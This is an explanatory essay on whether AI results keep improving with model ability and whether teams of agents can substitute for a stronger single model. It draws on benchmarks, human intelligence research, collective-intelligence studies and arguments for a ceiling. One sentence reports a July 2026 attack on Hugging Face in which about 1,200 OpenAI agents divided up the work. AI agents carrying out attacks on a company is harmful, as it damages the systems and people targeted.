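# Returns to intelligence in AI systems: thresholds, teams of agents and capability forecasts

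## The two questions and the terms they need

The returns to intelligence are how much results improve when whatever is doing the work becomes more capable. Much of what people expect from AI over the coming years depends on how they answer two questions about these returns. Do results keep improving as ability increases, or do they stop improving past some point? And can many cooperating AI systems match a single system that is more capable than any of them?

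Suppose a laboratory wants a proof of an open conjecture and has enough computing power for one of two plans. It can run its strongest model alone for a week, or spend the week running a thousand copies of a weaker model that needs less computing power. Each copy would get its own piece of the problem, and all of them would share a place to leave notes. If the conjecture splits into a thousand cases that the weaker model can handle, the copies will probably do much better. If the proof depends on one construction that the weaker model never produces, they will finish the easy parts and get stuck. A mathematician looking at the conjecture beforehand often can't tell which kind it is.

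Real projects tend to mix the two plans, which makes it hard to learn from them. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that a team of 10,000 copies of an advanced, unreleased OpenAI model settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The proof alone doesn't show how much of the success came from the number of copies and how much from the ability of each.

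### Models, agents and teams

A *model* is a trained AI network, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. An *agent* is one running copy of a model that uses tools over many steps, such as searching the web or running code, and chooses the next step based on the results. According to The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #1*, an agent differs from ordinary automation because it makes the plan as well as carrying it out, rather than following one that somebody wrote beforehand.

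One model can run as a single agent or as ten thousand. An *agent team* is several agents that work on one task and pass information to each other. Press reports usually say "swarm", which CBS News defines in *What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?* as a group of AIs working together toward a shared goal. If a thousand agents try the same puzzle without passing information to each other, they make a thousand separate attempts, and somebody still has to pick the best one.

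*Inference compute* is the computation a model uses while working on a task, rather than during training. Engineers often count it in tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. More of it usually helps. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, compared this to the SAT in an interview with Patel (2026), *Noam Brown*, saying that a student with five hours will probably do a lot better than one with five minutes. But more compute can also mean a longer wait, and nobody wants to wait three years for an answer. Running agents side by side shortens the wait but is somewhat less efficient, because no single agent has the whole context.

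So a team is partly a way of using more inference compute per hour. Measuring what the teamwork itself contributes requires an *equal-budget comparison*, in which the team and a single agent get the same total budget of compute, tokens or money.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Terminal-Bench 2.1, for example, covers command-line work that requires planning, several tools and repeated attempts, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6 gets better at cybersecurity* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI launches Claude Mythos rival GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8% on it in June 2026, and 91.9% in a mode that delegates work to sub-agents running in parallel. The higher score means more than a quarter fewer failures. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from cooperation, because the scores compare two modes of a product, and the one with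 sub-agents may simply use more tokens. A system at 92% can gain at most eight more points however much it improves, so a score may flatten only because the test has too few hard tasks left.

A *verifier* is a procedure that reliably tells a correct answer from a wrong one. A good test suite does this for software. In mathematics, people and now AI systems write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*, but a mathematician who has checked that the theorem is stated correctly needn't read the rest. A verifier makes a thousand attempts worth having even if 999 of them fail, because it can pick out the one that succeeded. If there is no verifier, somebody has to judge the attempts,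 and the team's results may be limited by how well that judge can recognize a correct answer.

### Three things people mean by "threshold"

Much of the argument about AI progress turns on thresholds, and people use the word for at least three different things.

A *threshold in returns* is a level of ability beyond which more ability adds little or nothing. Tic-tac-toe has one because nobody can beat a player who makes no mistakes, so a superintelligence would only draw with a careful ten-year-old. Predicting a fair coin toss has one at zero skill, because the error is *irreducible*, meaning that no reasoner can remove it. The dispute is over whether science, engineering or politics have such a threshold at a level AI could reach. The AI researcher François Chollet is among those who think intelligence has a ceiling.

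Returns can also shrink for a long time without reaching zero. The word "saturation", which describes results flattening as an input grows, tends to blur the difference between shrinking and stopping. The futurist Ramez Naam ranks several cases by how severely returns shrink. If output grows as the input raised to the power 0.5, doubling the output takes four times the input. At a power of 0.2 it takes 32 times the input, and at 0.1 it takes 1,024 times. Logarithmic returns are more severe, since each tenfold increase in the input adds the same fixed amount of output. In the most severe case, each tenfold increase adds less than the one before, whether or not there is a ceiling. Naam is discussing the number of agents, but the ranking applies equally well to ability, time or compute. A power of 0.1 and a hard ceiling look much alike to someone paying for the input this year, but they are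 quite different to a forecaster, because the input may become a thousand times cheaper.

An *entry threshold* is a level of ability below which a system cannot do a task at all, however many tries or helpers it has. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the key step of a proof on each independent try, and a verifier will recognise the step if the model finds it. A thousand tries then give about a 63% chance of at least one success. If the chance per try is one in a million, a thousand tries give a 0.1% chance. If it is zero, no number of tries will succeed. When the chance is above zero, the threshold is soft, and whether a failure counts as inability or too few tries depends partly on how many tries the laboratory can run.

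Another term is *the accuracy above which pooling answers helps*. If three agents answer a yes-or-no question, make mistakes independently, and are each right 60% of the time, their majority answer is right 64.8% of the time. When each agent's accuracy is only 40%, the majority's falls to 35.2%, which is worse than any single agent's. The threshold is 50%, and adding voters raises the majority's accuracy if the agents are above it and lowers it if they are below. The threshold changes when there are more than two possible answers. Agents that are copies of one model are also likely to share mistakes, which undermines the assumption of independence.

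Evidence about one of these doesn't transfer to the others. If a small model fails at a task after a million tries, that suggests the task has an entry threshold, which is some evidence that ability matters up to that level. It isn't evidence about whether ability still matters well above that level. Likewise, a vote among poor guessers can give the wrong answer in a field where a slightly better guesser would do very well.

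### The same work sooner, or work that was out of reach

Much of the vocabulary for comparing numbers with ability comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes three forms of superintelligence. A *speed superintelligence* can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster (Pablo, *Speed superintelligence*, Effective Altruism Forum wiki). A *collective superintelligence* consists of a large number of smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system (Leo and Pablo, *Collective superintelligence*). A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent (Pablo and Leo, *Quality superintelligence*). Bostrom illustrates this last form with the difference between humans and other animals.

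On this division, greater speed gets the same work done sooner, while higher quality allows work that was out of reach. It is less clear where a collective fits. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, argues that a comparable speed superintelligence can do anything a collective can, at least as well. A collective needs a task that splits into parallel parts, has more communication overhead, and has no single member that works as fast. For example, someone looking up a fact online at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at normal speed find it only a bit sooner than one. A group can bring together people with different knowledge and approaches, but the guide replies that one fast system could take up the different approaches in turn.

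The argument is sound, but it leaves out deadlines. By Patel's account, the Navier–Stokes team used 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. If all 10,000 agents ran throughout, a single agent producing the same tokens at the same average pace would have needed 880,000 hours, or about a century. A lone agent might have needed far fewer tokens, since it wouldn't have had to exchange messages or risk repeating another agent's work. But people are unlikely to start a computation that would take even twenty years, so a team that in theory only speeds up the work can make the difference between doing it and not doing it.

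Bostrom also says that the three forms differ in their *direct reach*, the tasks each is suited to do as it stands, but have the same *indirect reach*, because each could eventually bring about the others. The obvious present-day example is AI research. As the newsletter Understanding AI points out, a team of agents that runs experiments doesn't itself get smarter, but the next model does.

### Four combinations of answers

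The answer to each question can be a matter of degree, and may well differ between fields such as mathematics and diplomacy. Comparing the extremes shows how much a forecast depends on the answers.

| | Teams can substitute for ability | Teams cannot substitute for ability |
|---|---|---|
| **Returns to ability continue** | Better models and more copies both raise capability. This is the easiest route to a fast takeoff, and total compute is a good guide to who leads. | Capability follows the best single model. A small lead in ability can matter more than a large lead in the number of agents. |
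| **Returns to ability saturate** | Leading models end up about equally useful. Advantage goes to whoever can run the most copies, and growth depends on hardware and money. | Progress slows on both routes. Experiments, data and the physical world set the pace. |

(*Takeoff* is the period in which AI passes from roughly human level to far beyond it.)

Several well-known models of takeoff assume large gains from adding AI researchers. Naam points to an illustrative model by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in which twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers, and to a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, in which doubling research labour speeds up software improvement about 2.6 times. Naam doubts such assumptions and reads the experiments so far as showing that adding agents increases speed much more than intelligence. Economists use an exponent, λ, to describe how much a workforce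 loses by working in parallel, so this part of the dispute can at least be measured.

The table doesn't show how hard it is to produce more ability. A smarter model might be very useful and also take ten times as much research effort as the last one. Writers who warn of diminishing returns in AI sometimes mean that each improvement is harder to find, and sometimes that each improvement is less useful. Only the second is a claim about returns to intelligence, but a forecast of takeoff has to account for both.

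### Why the question became practical in 2026

For most of this debate, teams of AI agents were hypothetical or not very good. According to Understanding AI, Brown compared the AIs of June 2025 to cavemen, each without the benefit of cooperation or a civilisation. Laboratories had trained their reasoning models to work alone, and messages from other agents tended to disrupt their reasoning.

That changed over about a year. Computertrends' *Dost bylo chatování, Anthropic a OpenAI chtějí, abyste jejich boty řídili* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI released products for supervising groups of agents on the same day in February 2026. Anthropic recommended its version for work that involves a lot of reading and splits into independent parts, such as reviewing a codebase, which is the easy case for a team. By September, Brown was describing a more ambitious approach, in which OpenAI sometimes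 trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages, and encourages them to reach objectives together. The results include the Navier–Stokes proof and a July attack on the AI company Hugging Face, in which CBS News counted about 1,200 OpenAI agents dividing up the work.

A laboratory with a fixed budget now has to choose between training a better model and running more copies of the one it has. The change in training also affects how far older experiments apply, because a team of models that had only learned to work alone may do badly for reasons that have little to do with teams.

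## Studies of high ability and of groups in people

Psychologists have studied versions of both questions in people for decades. Some follow children into middle age to see whether higher test scores keep predicting greater achievement. Others give the same tasks to many small groups and try to explain why some groups do better. People differ from AI systems in ways that limit what a forecaster can learn from this work, but it provides the longest record of any reasoners' careers.

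### The threshold hypothesis

According to the *threshold hypothesis*, intelligence helps people to be creative up to an IQ of about 120, beyond which more intelligence adds little or nothing. IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about one person in eleven scores above 120. If the hypothesis is right, many university students are already past the point where more intelligence would make them much more creative.

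*A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence* (Weiss, Steger and colleagues, 2020) traces the hypothesis to the psychologist J. P. Guilford, who had claimed something different. He thought a high IQ was almost necessary for producing many different ideas, but not sufficient. On that view, people with low scores are rarely creative, while people with high scores may or may not be. This is closer to an entry threshold, and it is compatible with returns to intelligence that never stop. When Guilford and a colleague looked for an IQ at which the relationship between IQ and creativity changed, they didn't find one.

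Many later researchers did find a threshold, often by splitting a sample at IQ 120 and comparing the correlation between intelligence and creativity on each side. (A correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, with 0 for no linear relationship and 1 for a perfect one.) But this method can make a linear relationship look like a threshold. Suppose the correlation is 0.40 in the whole population, both quantities follow the usual bell curve, and every extra IQ point helps equally. People above 120 have similar IQs, with a standard deviation of only about 6, so IQ accounts for less of the difference in their creativity. The correlation is then about 0.35 below 120 and 0.17 above it. Statisticians call this effect *range restriction*. Tests make the problem worse because they contain few questions hard enough to tell the highest scorers apart.

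Weiss and colleagues used methods that don't require splitting the sample, and found no threshold in either of two samples, of 456 and 438 people. They also noted that nearly every earlier study had reported a different threshold. One group put the threshold at IQ 100 for the originality of people's ideas, at 85 for one way of counting ideas and at 120 for another, and found none for creative achievements.

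Chiang, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Relationship Between Intelligence and Creative Potential*, gave 9,358 students in Hong Kong a reasoning test and asked them to list uses for an everyday object, such as a newspaper. They found no break at an IQ of 120, but their best-fitting model had a bend at about 102. Ten more IQ points went with about one more use below the bend and about 0.3 more above it. The evidence for the bend is fairly weak, because the model that includes it fits only slightly better than a straight line, and a sample with an average IQ of about 120 has few people below 102. Listing uses for an object is also very different from inventing something.

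### Differences within the top 1%

Studies of what people go on to do address the question more directly. The best known is the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth. It began in 1971 and has followed more than 5,000 talented young people, according to Wai and Brown (2021) in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*.

Lubinski and Benbow (2021), who direct the study, argue in *Intellectual Precocity* that most earlier research couldn't have detected differences at the top even if they were large. More than a third of the range of ability lies within the top 1%, but a test designed for ordinary pupils can't measure it, because everyone in that group gets nearly everything right. Besides a harder test, researchers need a large sample, achievements rare enough to separate very successful people from moderately successful ones, and enough years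 for those achievements to happen.

They solved the first problem by giving children of about 13 the SAT, a university entrance exam for 17- and 18-year-olds. If they had waited until the same children were 17, nearly all of them would have scored at the top of the scale, as the strongest AI models do on nearly solved benchmarks.

In *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis*, Robertson, Smeets and colleagues (2010) divided 2,385 participants, all in the top 1% of ability, into quarters by their SAT scores at age 13 and compared their accomplishments more than 25 years later. The odds of having a doctorate in science, technology, engineering or mathematics were 18.2 times as high in the top quarter as in the bottom quarter. The ratio was 6.1 for patents and 5.9 for publications in those fields. Odds are the chance that an outcome happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so these ratios somewhat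 overstate how much more likely the outcomes were. Even the bottom quarter did far better than the general population, in which about 1% of people have a patent.

Credentials can't fully explain why people with high test scores go on to achieve more. In *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008) sorted 1,586 participants by their highest degree. Among people with the same level of degree, those with higher mathematics scores at 13 were still more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. Lubinski and Benbow report similar findings after allowing for the calibre of people's universities. High scorers may also have had more ambition or more help, which no study of this kind can fully rule out.

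The advantage of higher ability continues within the top 1%. Among 320 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 for mathematical or verbal reasoning, 44% earned doctorates and 15% obtained patents. In a second sample of 259 people, from a talent search at Duke University, the figures were 37% and 9%. Both groups achieved more than typical members of the top 1%. But even extreme ability does not guarantee any particular achievement, since 85% of the first group never obtained a patent.

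The choice of which ability to measure also matters. In the late 1970s, the researchers gave 563 of the participants tests of spatial reasoning as well as the SAT. Of these, 160 had a patent or a refereed publication by age 48. Mathematical and verbal SAT scores accounted for 10.5% of the variation in which kind of creative work they had done, and spatial scores accounted for another 7.5%. A researcher with only the two SAT scores might have concluded that people with equal scores were equally able, and attributed the remaining differences to luck.

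### Small correlations and steady returns

Other researchers report weak correlations, which may seem to conflict with these results. Wai and Brown describe a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) in which the correlation between cognitive ability and creative achievement was 0.16. Ability therefore accounted for less than 3% of the variation in creative achievement, a share found by squaring the correlation. The correlation for achievement in science was 0.19.

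Part of the gap comes from measurement, because most of the pooled studies relied on a self-report questionnaire of achievements and the meta-analysis left out samples of gifted people. A low correlation is also compatible with steady returns, since it means that ability matters little compared with other differences between people, such as interests, health, money and luck. If each additional IQ point raised someone's chance of getting a patent by the same small amount, ability could explain only a few per cent of the variation in who gets one, even though its returns never levelled off.

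Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021), in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, looked across the whole population for a level of ability beyond which higher scores stop being beneficial, and found none. They used four representative cohorts from the United States and the United Kingdom, totalling 48,558 people, and compared ability in youth with later outcomes in work, education, health and social life. Ability explained between 0.2% and 25.6% of the variation, on average, depending on the outcome. Allowing the relationship to curve explained only another 0.1%. Nearly all the curves were either too slight to matter or failed to appear again in other cohorts or survey waves.

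A representative sample of this size would contain only about five people from the top 1 in 10,000, so it couldn't detect a plateau at that level. The precocious-youth study has hundreds of such people but almost nobody of average ability. Together, the two kinds of sample make a threshold near IQ 120 very unlikely for most measured outcomes.

The best evidence on the other side comes from earnings. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, matched the military test scores of 59,000 Swedish men to their later pay. Average ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year and then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly worse on the tests than the men just below them in pay.

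This result shows how able high earners are, but not how much very able people earn. If ability always raises a person's chance of becoming rich, but becoming rich also takes a lot of luck, then most of the rich could be fairly able people who got lucky, because there are many more of them than exceptionally able people. Average ability would then level off among top earners, even though an exceptionally able person still had the best chance of joining them.

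The plateau may also be specific to the Swedish data. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023), a preliminary note, repeats the analysis with Finnish military and earnings records for at least 336,000 men. The two countries' results look much alike for the lower 90% of earners. Above that, average ability in Finland keeps rising, and does so faster towards the top. Average earnings in Finland also rise with ability across the whole range, most steeply near the top. Terviö calls the difference between the countries a mystery. The note also cites a study in which inventors made up about 7% of the Finnish men with the highest score on a visual reasoning test and less than 1% of those below the median.

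Many of these outcomes are prizes in a competition, which makes it harder to use them to forecast the effects of AI. A university with one permanent post gives it to the best applicant, and if every applicant became smarter it would still have one post. Career outcomes may therefore overstate what society gains from additional ability, but they may also understate it, since most of the value of a scientific discovery goes to people other than the discoverer. All of the evidence also stops at the top of the human range. Returns that continue up to the best of 10,000 people make a ceiling just above that level somewhat less plausible, but they are weak evidence about a system far beyond it.

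### Do groups have an intelligence of their own?

In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Anita Woolley and colleagues proposed that groups have something like an IQ. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a single factor called general intelligence. To look for a similar pattern among groups, Woolley's team put 699 people into groups of two to five and gave each group a range of tasks, including visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation.

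One factor accounted for over 40% of the variation in the groups' scores and predicted how well they did on a harder task afterwards. Its correlation with members' average intelligence was only about 0.15, meaning the two shared roughly 2% of their variation. Groups tended to do better if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes and if no one dominated the conversation.

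*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021), by a team that Christoph Riedl led and that included Woolley, pooled 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. The team again found a general factor. How the members of a group worked together predicted this factor better than how skilled they were.

Other psychologists doubt both parts of the claim. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson (2017) re-examined the data then available and argued that the general factor explained too little of the variation on many individual tasks to count as general. They also suggested that a few groups making little effort could create the appearance of a general factor, because low effort lowers a group's scores on every task. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) ran three new studies with 312 people. They found that some groups did better across tasks, but members' individual IQs accounted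 for about 80% of the difference. Neither taking turns in conversation nor having more women in the group made a reliable difference.

The 2% and 80% estimates are hard to reconcile. Statistical method probably explains some of the gap, because Bates and Gupta's models separate ability from measurement error, which weakens simple correlations. Range restriction probably matters too. If researchers assign people to groups of three at random, strong and weak members partly cancel out, and the standard deviation of the groups' average IQs is about 9 instead of 15, so skill can make less difference. Riedl's team had far more data, but their result is about groups with fairly similar members. Bates and Gupta's sample is small enough that 80% may well be too high.

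Even a settled answer would not tell us how a group compares with one exceptional person, which is the comparison that matters most for agent teams. The general factor describes why one group does better than another, so a group could score well on it and still do much worse than that person.

### Kasparov against the World

In June 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the highest-rated chess player in the world, began an online game, hosted by Microsoft, against anyone who wanted to join. His opponents, known as the World, chose their moves by vote, and each side had a day for each move. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

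Garry Kasparov's 1999 game against the World was close, and voting alone doesn't explain why. Anatoly Karpov had played a similar but much faster game against internet voters in 1996 and beaten them in 32 moves. In 1999 the organisers appointed four strong young players to recommend moves and set up a public forum for discussing them. One of the four, the 15-year-old Irina Krush, worked closely with people on the forum. She and her helpers collected the forum's suggestions into a large tree of possible continuations and checked the branches, and she used the result to make her recommendations. On the tenth move the World played an idea of hers that was new to chess theory and led to a complicated, roughly balanced position. From then until about the fiftieth move, the voters followed her advice.

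So for most of the game the World behaved more like a research team with an editor than like an electorate. Thousands of people could look for good moves, but somebody had to discard the bad ones, keep track of the rest, and stop the voters from switching plans every day. This arrangement stopped working in the endgame, where a single inaccurate move can lose the game. At move 51 the voters narrowly rejected Krush's recommendation, and at move 58 her analysis didn't appear in time for the vote.

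Kasparov's game against the World is evidence that organisation can bring a group well above the level of its typical member. It is sometimes also used as evidence that many weak players can nearly match a very strong one, but it supports that claim less well, because the forum attracted several grandmasters and people used chess programs to check their analysis. Kasparov could also read the public forum, which helped him. Chess suits this sort of collaboration unusually well because a suggested line is quick to state and other players can often refute it within minutes. With a less reliable way to test ideas, 50,000 suggestions might have hindered the group more than they helped.

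### The case for societies of AI

Two recent papers use the success of human groups as a guide to AI. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds rather than from better individual brains. Intelligence in primates grew with the size of their social groups. Language let knowledge build up without each generation rediscovering it. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let institutions coordinate over longer periods than any one member could. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy. Evans and colleagues expect the next leap to come from billions of people and AI agents working together, and think the picture of a single mind improving itself is almost certainly wrong.

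The history is a good reason to take organisation seriously, but it's weak evidence about how organisation compares with ability. Human brains have hardly changed since the Sumerians, so nearly all the improvement came from the things people could improve, which were organisation, knowledge and tools. AI developers can also improve the individual mind. The primate example may even support the importance of individual ability, since the theory behind it links larger groups to larger brains. Our ancestors may have had to reach an entry threshold of individual ability before they could begin to develop language and accumulate knowledge.

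Evans and colleagues also cite earlier work in which Evans, Agüera y Arcas and others found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce something like a debate as they think, in which different perspectives question and correct each other. Developers had rewarded these models for accuracy but had not trained them to debate. When the researchers encouraged the conversational style, accuracy on hard problems improved. This suggests that AI can gain some of the benefits of discussion. But if one model can get them by arguing with itself, there is reason to expect less from adding a second copy.

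Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, describe three advantages of groups. First, people with different methods search more of the possible solutions, so one can make progress where another gets stuck. Second, a group with different methods is less likely to settle on a wrong answer too early. For decades most doctors believed that stomach acid caused peptic ulcers, partly because an influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria, but a few researchers kept working on the bacterial explanation, which turned out to be correct. Third, a group can include both careful people and people who take risks, while one person would find it difficult to be both.

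All three benefits depend on the members being different. Singer and Garzino Demo accept this. They don't think that asking a model to criticise its own work is enough, because the same model has the same gaps in its training. They see some value in making copies of one model respond more randomly or giving them different roles, such as economist and political theorist. They expect mistakes to overlap least when the models have different training data or designs.

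This seems right about missing knowledge, but self-criticism can still help. People often find mistakes in their own work the next morning without having learned anything new, and a model that makes a slip in one attempt may notice it in another. But if the model has never learned a fact about a chemical reaction, running a thousand copies of it probably won't supply that fact.

The examples from the history of science also leave the main comparison open. Singer and Garzino Demo cite DNA, CRISPR gene editing and the COVID-19 vaccines as discoveries that came from many people trying different approaches, but the people who made them were also very able. Lubinski and Benbow's high scorers publish and patent within the same scientific communities, so science may both need many minds and benefit from more able ones.

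### How copies of a model differ from people

Members of a human group naturally have different teachers, experiences and habits. Copies of one model share their training and some of their mistakes, so a team of 10,000 copies may contain much less variety than a crowd of 10,000 people. But the Navier–Stokes team succeeded even though it consisted of copies of a single model, unlike the teams Singer and Garzino Demo recommend. Dividing the work and making many attempts may be enough in a field with a verifier, such as mathematics.

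Agents can communicate more easily than people in some ways. Singer and Garzino Demo point out that diversity in human groups leads to misunderstandings, friction and time spent coordinating, while models with different designs don't come to dislike each other. An agent can also send a colleague its complete notes in an instant, although reading them still takes compute. Economists' estimates of how much human research teams lose by working in parallel therefore include some losses that agents may avoid. It is unclear what corresponds in a model to the social skills that Woolley's team measured, or whether a model acquires them by practising with other agents.

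The biggest difference between human groups and teams of AI agents is probably the range of ability. Riedl's finding that teamwork matters more than skill comes from groups whose members had fairly similar skill. If the researchers had compared groups of chess beginners with groups of grandmasters, skill would have explained nearly all of the difference in results. Successive AI models can differ by that much on a particular task, so a laboratory choosing between a hundred copies of an old model and one copy of a new one may be making a comparison that no study of human groups has covered.

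## Arguments that intelligence has a ceiling, and the record so far

Studies of people can't show whether returns to intelligence continue far beyond the human range, so some writers have tried to settle the question by reasoning from what intelligence is or from how much of the world anyone could predict. Their arguments can now be checked against what AI systems have done. By late 2026, these systems had caught up with very good human forecasters and solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

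### Chollet's ratio

François Chollet, who designs tests that compare AI with people, argued in a much-discussed series of posts in March 2026 that intelligence has a ceiling. He thinks it is a mistake to think of intelligence as being like height, which could in principle increase forever, and so to imagine a future AI with an IQ of 10,000. The economics writer Noah Smith quotes the posts on the blog Noahpinion.

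Chollet's argument starts from his definition of intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Roughly, he divides how well the system handles unfamiliar tasks by how much information it needed to reach that level, counting both built-in knowledge and experience. By this definition, a program that plays excellent chess after millions of games may be less intelligent than a child who plays passably after twenty.

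The next step in the argument is that a ratio of this kind has a best possible value. In the game of twenty questions, each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of possibilities, so picking out one object from about a million takes 20 answers. A good player might need 23, and even a superintelligence could not reliably do it in fewer than 20. Chollet compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, because there is little left to gain once the ball is nearly round.

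Finally, Chollet suggests that people may already be fairly close to the limit, though smart individuals fall somewhat short of it. Machines will also have advantages such as speed, a larger working memory and perfect recall, but he thinks people can get most of those from external tools. If that's right, a group of scientists with good computers isn't far below the most intelligent system possible.

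Much of this argument depends on Chollet's definition of intelligence, a ratio that leaves out time. Two systems that learn equally well from the same information count as equally intelligent even if one takes an afternoon and the other takes a century, a difference that would matter a great deal to a laboratory. Even if Chollet is right about a limit on learning efficiency, results could keep improving with ability in the ordinary sense, which includes speed and memory.

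The claim that people are near the limit also needs evidence, and it's hard to see where it would come from. Nobody knows how little information a perfect learner would need to learn chemistry, whereas the best possible score in twenty questions is easy to work out. The usual theoretical ideal is Solomonoff induction, a method that considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to the shorter ones. No real computer can carry it out, so nobody can measure how far people fall short of it.

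One of Chollet's own benchmarks, ARC-AGI-3, comes closest to a test. It puts a player into a simple video game without instructions and counts the actions the player needs to work out the goal and reach it. When it came out in March 2026, people could solve all 135 games and every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. This seemed to be good evidence that people learn unusually efficiently. By September, OpenAI's newest model had scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that that model's successor scored 100%, though only with a special set-up.

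A model's score can depend heavily on the test set-up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model's score tripled when the company let it keep its previous reasoning and condense its notes as they grew long. So part of what had looked like a lack of intelligence was a lack of memory, which Chollet's definition treats as separate from intelligence.

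A perfect score doesn't show whether people are near the optimum, because the benchmark compares each AI with the second-best of ten first-time players and gives no extra credit for using fewer actions than that person did. Removing this cap would help test the idea, since if people are close to the limit, no AI should be able to learn these games in, say, a fifth as many actions. Even then, the benchmark would test only part of Chollet's ratio, because counting actions ignores the enormous amount of text used to train a model.

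The blogger Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, accepts that learning efficiency has a limit but rejects the claim about tools. A notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner can still think about only around seven at once. If a pattern shows up only when someone considers all 500 together, better storage won't reveal it. Towell's example is protein folding, in which thousands of parts of a molecule affect each other simultaneously. Scientists with supercomputers spent decades trying to predict protein shapes before the AI system AlphaFold did it well.

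This seems to me the weakest point in Chollet's case too. In his own terms, people also built AlphaFold with external tools, and once tools of that kind count, "people with tools" includes people with AI.

AlphaFold learned from a large database of protein structures that people had measured one by one, so its success also depended heavily on data.

### Limited information, chaos and irreducible error

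Smith suggests that data may set a ceiling on what intelligence can do. If intelligence is the ability to extract information from data, then even an infinitely capable system can extract only what the data contain. Smith observes that talking to the mathematician Terence Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but Tao's advice on where to have lunch would probably sound like any other smart person's, because there may be no way to be much better at choosing lunch. Smith also quotes the investor Clifford Sosin, who says that a smarter reasoner fills the gaps between known facts faster and better but doesn't produce new facts.

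But it is hard for people working with a set of data to tell when they have learned all they can from it. Around 1600, the astronomer Tycho Brahe left behind the best measurements of the planets yet made. His assistant Longomontanus used them to build a system of circular motions, while Johannes Kepler used them to discover that Mars moves in an ellipse. Someone who had seen only Longomontanus's system might have concluded that there was nothing more to learn from the data. A smarter reasoner can also choose better experiments, and so learn more new facts for the same money.

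Chaos is an obstacle that is harder to overcome. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, tiny errors in measuring the present grow into huge errors in predicting the future. If errors double every day, measuring today's conditions a thousand times more precisely extends a useful forecast by only about ten days, and another thousandfold improvement adds about ten more. The length of the forecast grows only with the logarithm of the precision, however intelligent the forecaster is. But chaos limits prediction more than it limits control, because an engineer who can measure and correct a system every second doesn't need to predict its behavior a month ahead.

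Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor turned this kind of reasoning into a prediction in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They think there are few real-world tasks at which AI can far outperform people, as it does at chess. They expect many other tasks to have high irreducible error, with human performance already close to the limit. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people worked in teams and had simple automated tools.

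A calculation shows why this is plausible. Suppose that, given everything anyone could know before an election, the incumbent has a 70% chance of winning. A common way to score forecasts is to square the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), so lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster says 70% and averages 0.21. A decent amateur who says 60% averages 0.22, and someone who knows nothing and says 50% averages 0.25. Nearly all of the amateur's error is irreducible, so even a superintelligence could improve on the amateur's score by only 0.01.

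Small gains in accuracy can still be worth a lot. If a betting market charges 60 cents for a contract that pays $1 when the incumbent wins, a forecaster who knows that the true chance is 70% makes an average profit of about 17% on each bet. The 70% depends on the forecaster's information. Somebody who finds a good local poll might move to 90%, so new information may reduce error that was irreducible without it.

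### Universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that humans are universal explainers, meaning they can understand anything that any being could understand. People sometimes take this for another argument that AI can't go far beyond us. Deutsch's model is the universal computer. A pocket calculator can do only a few kinds of sum, but a machine that can follow arbitrary programs can compute whatever any other computer can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks human minds crossed a similar line, and that there is no higher kind of mind.

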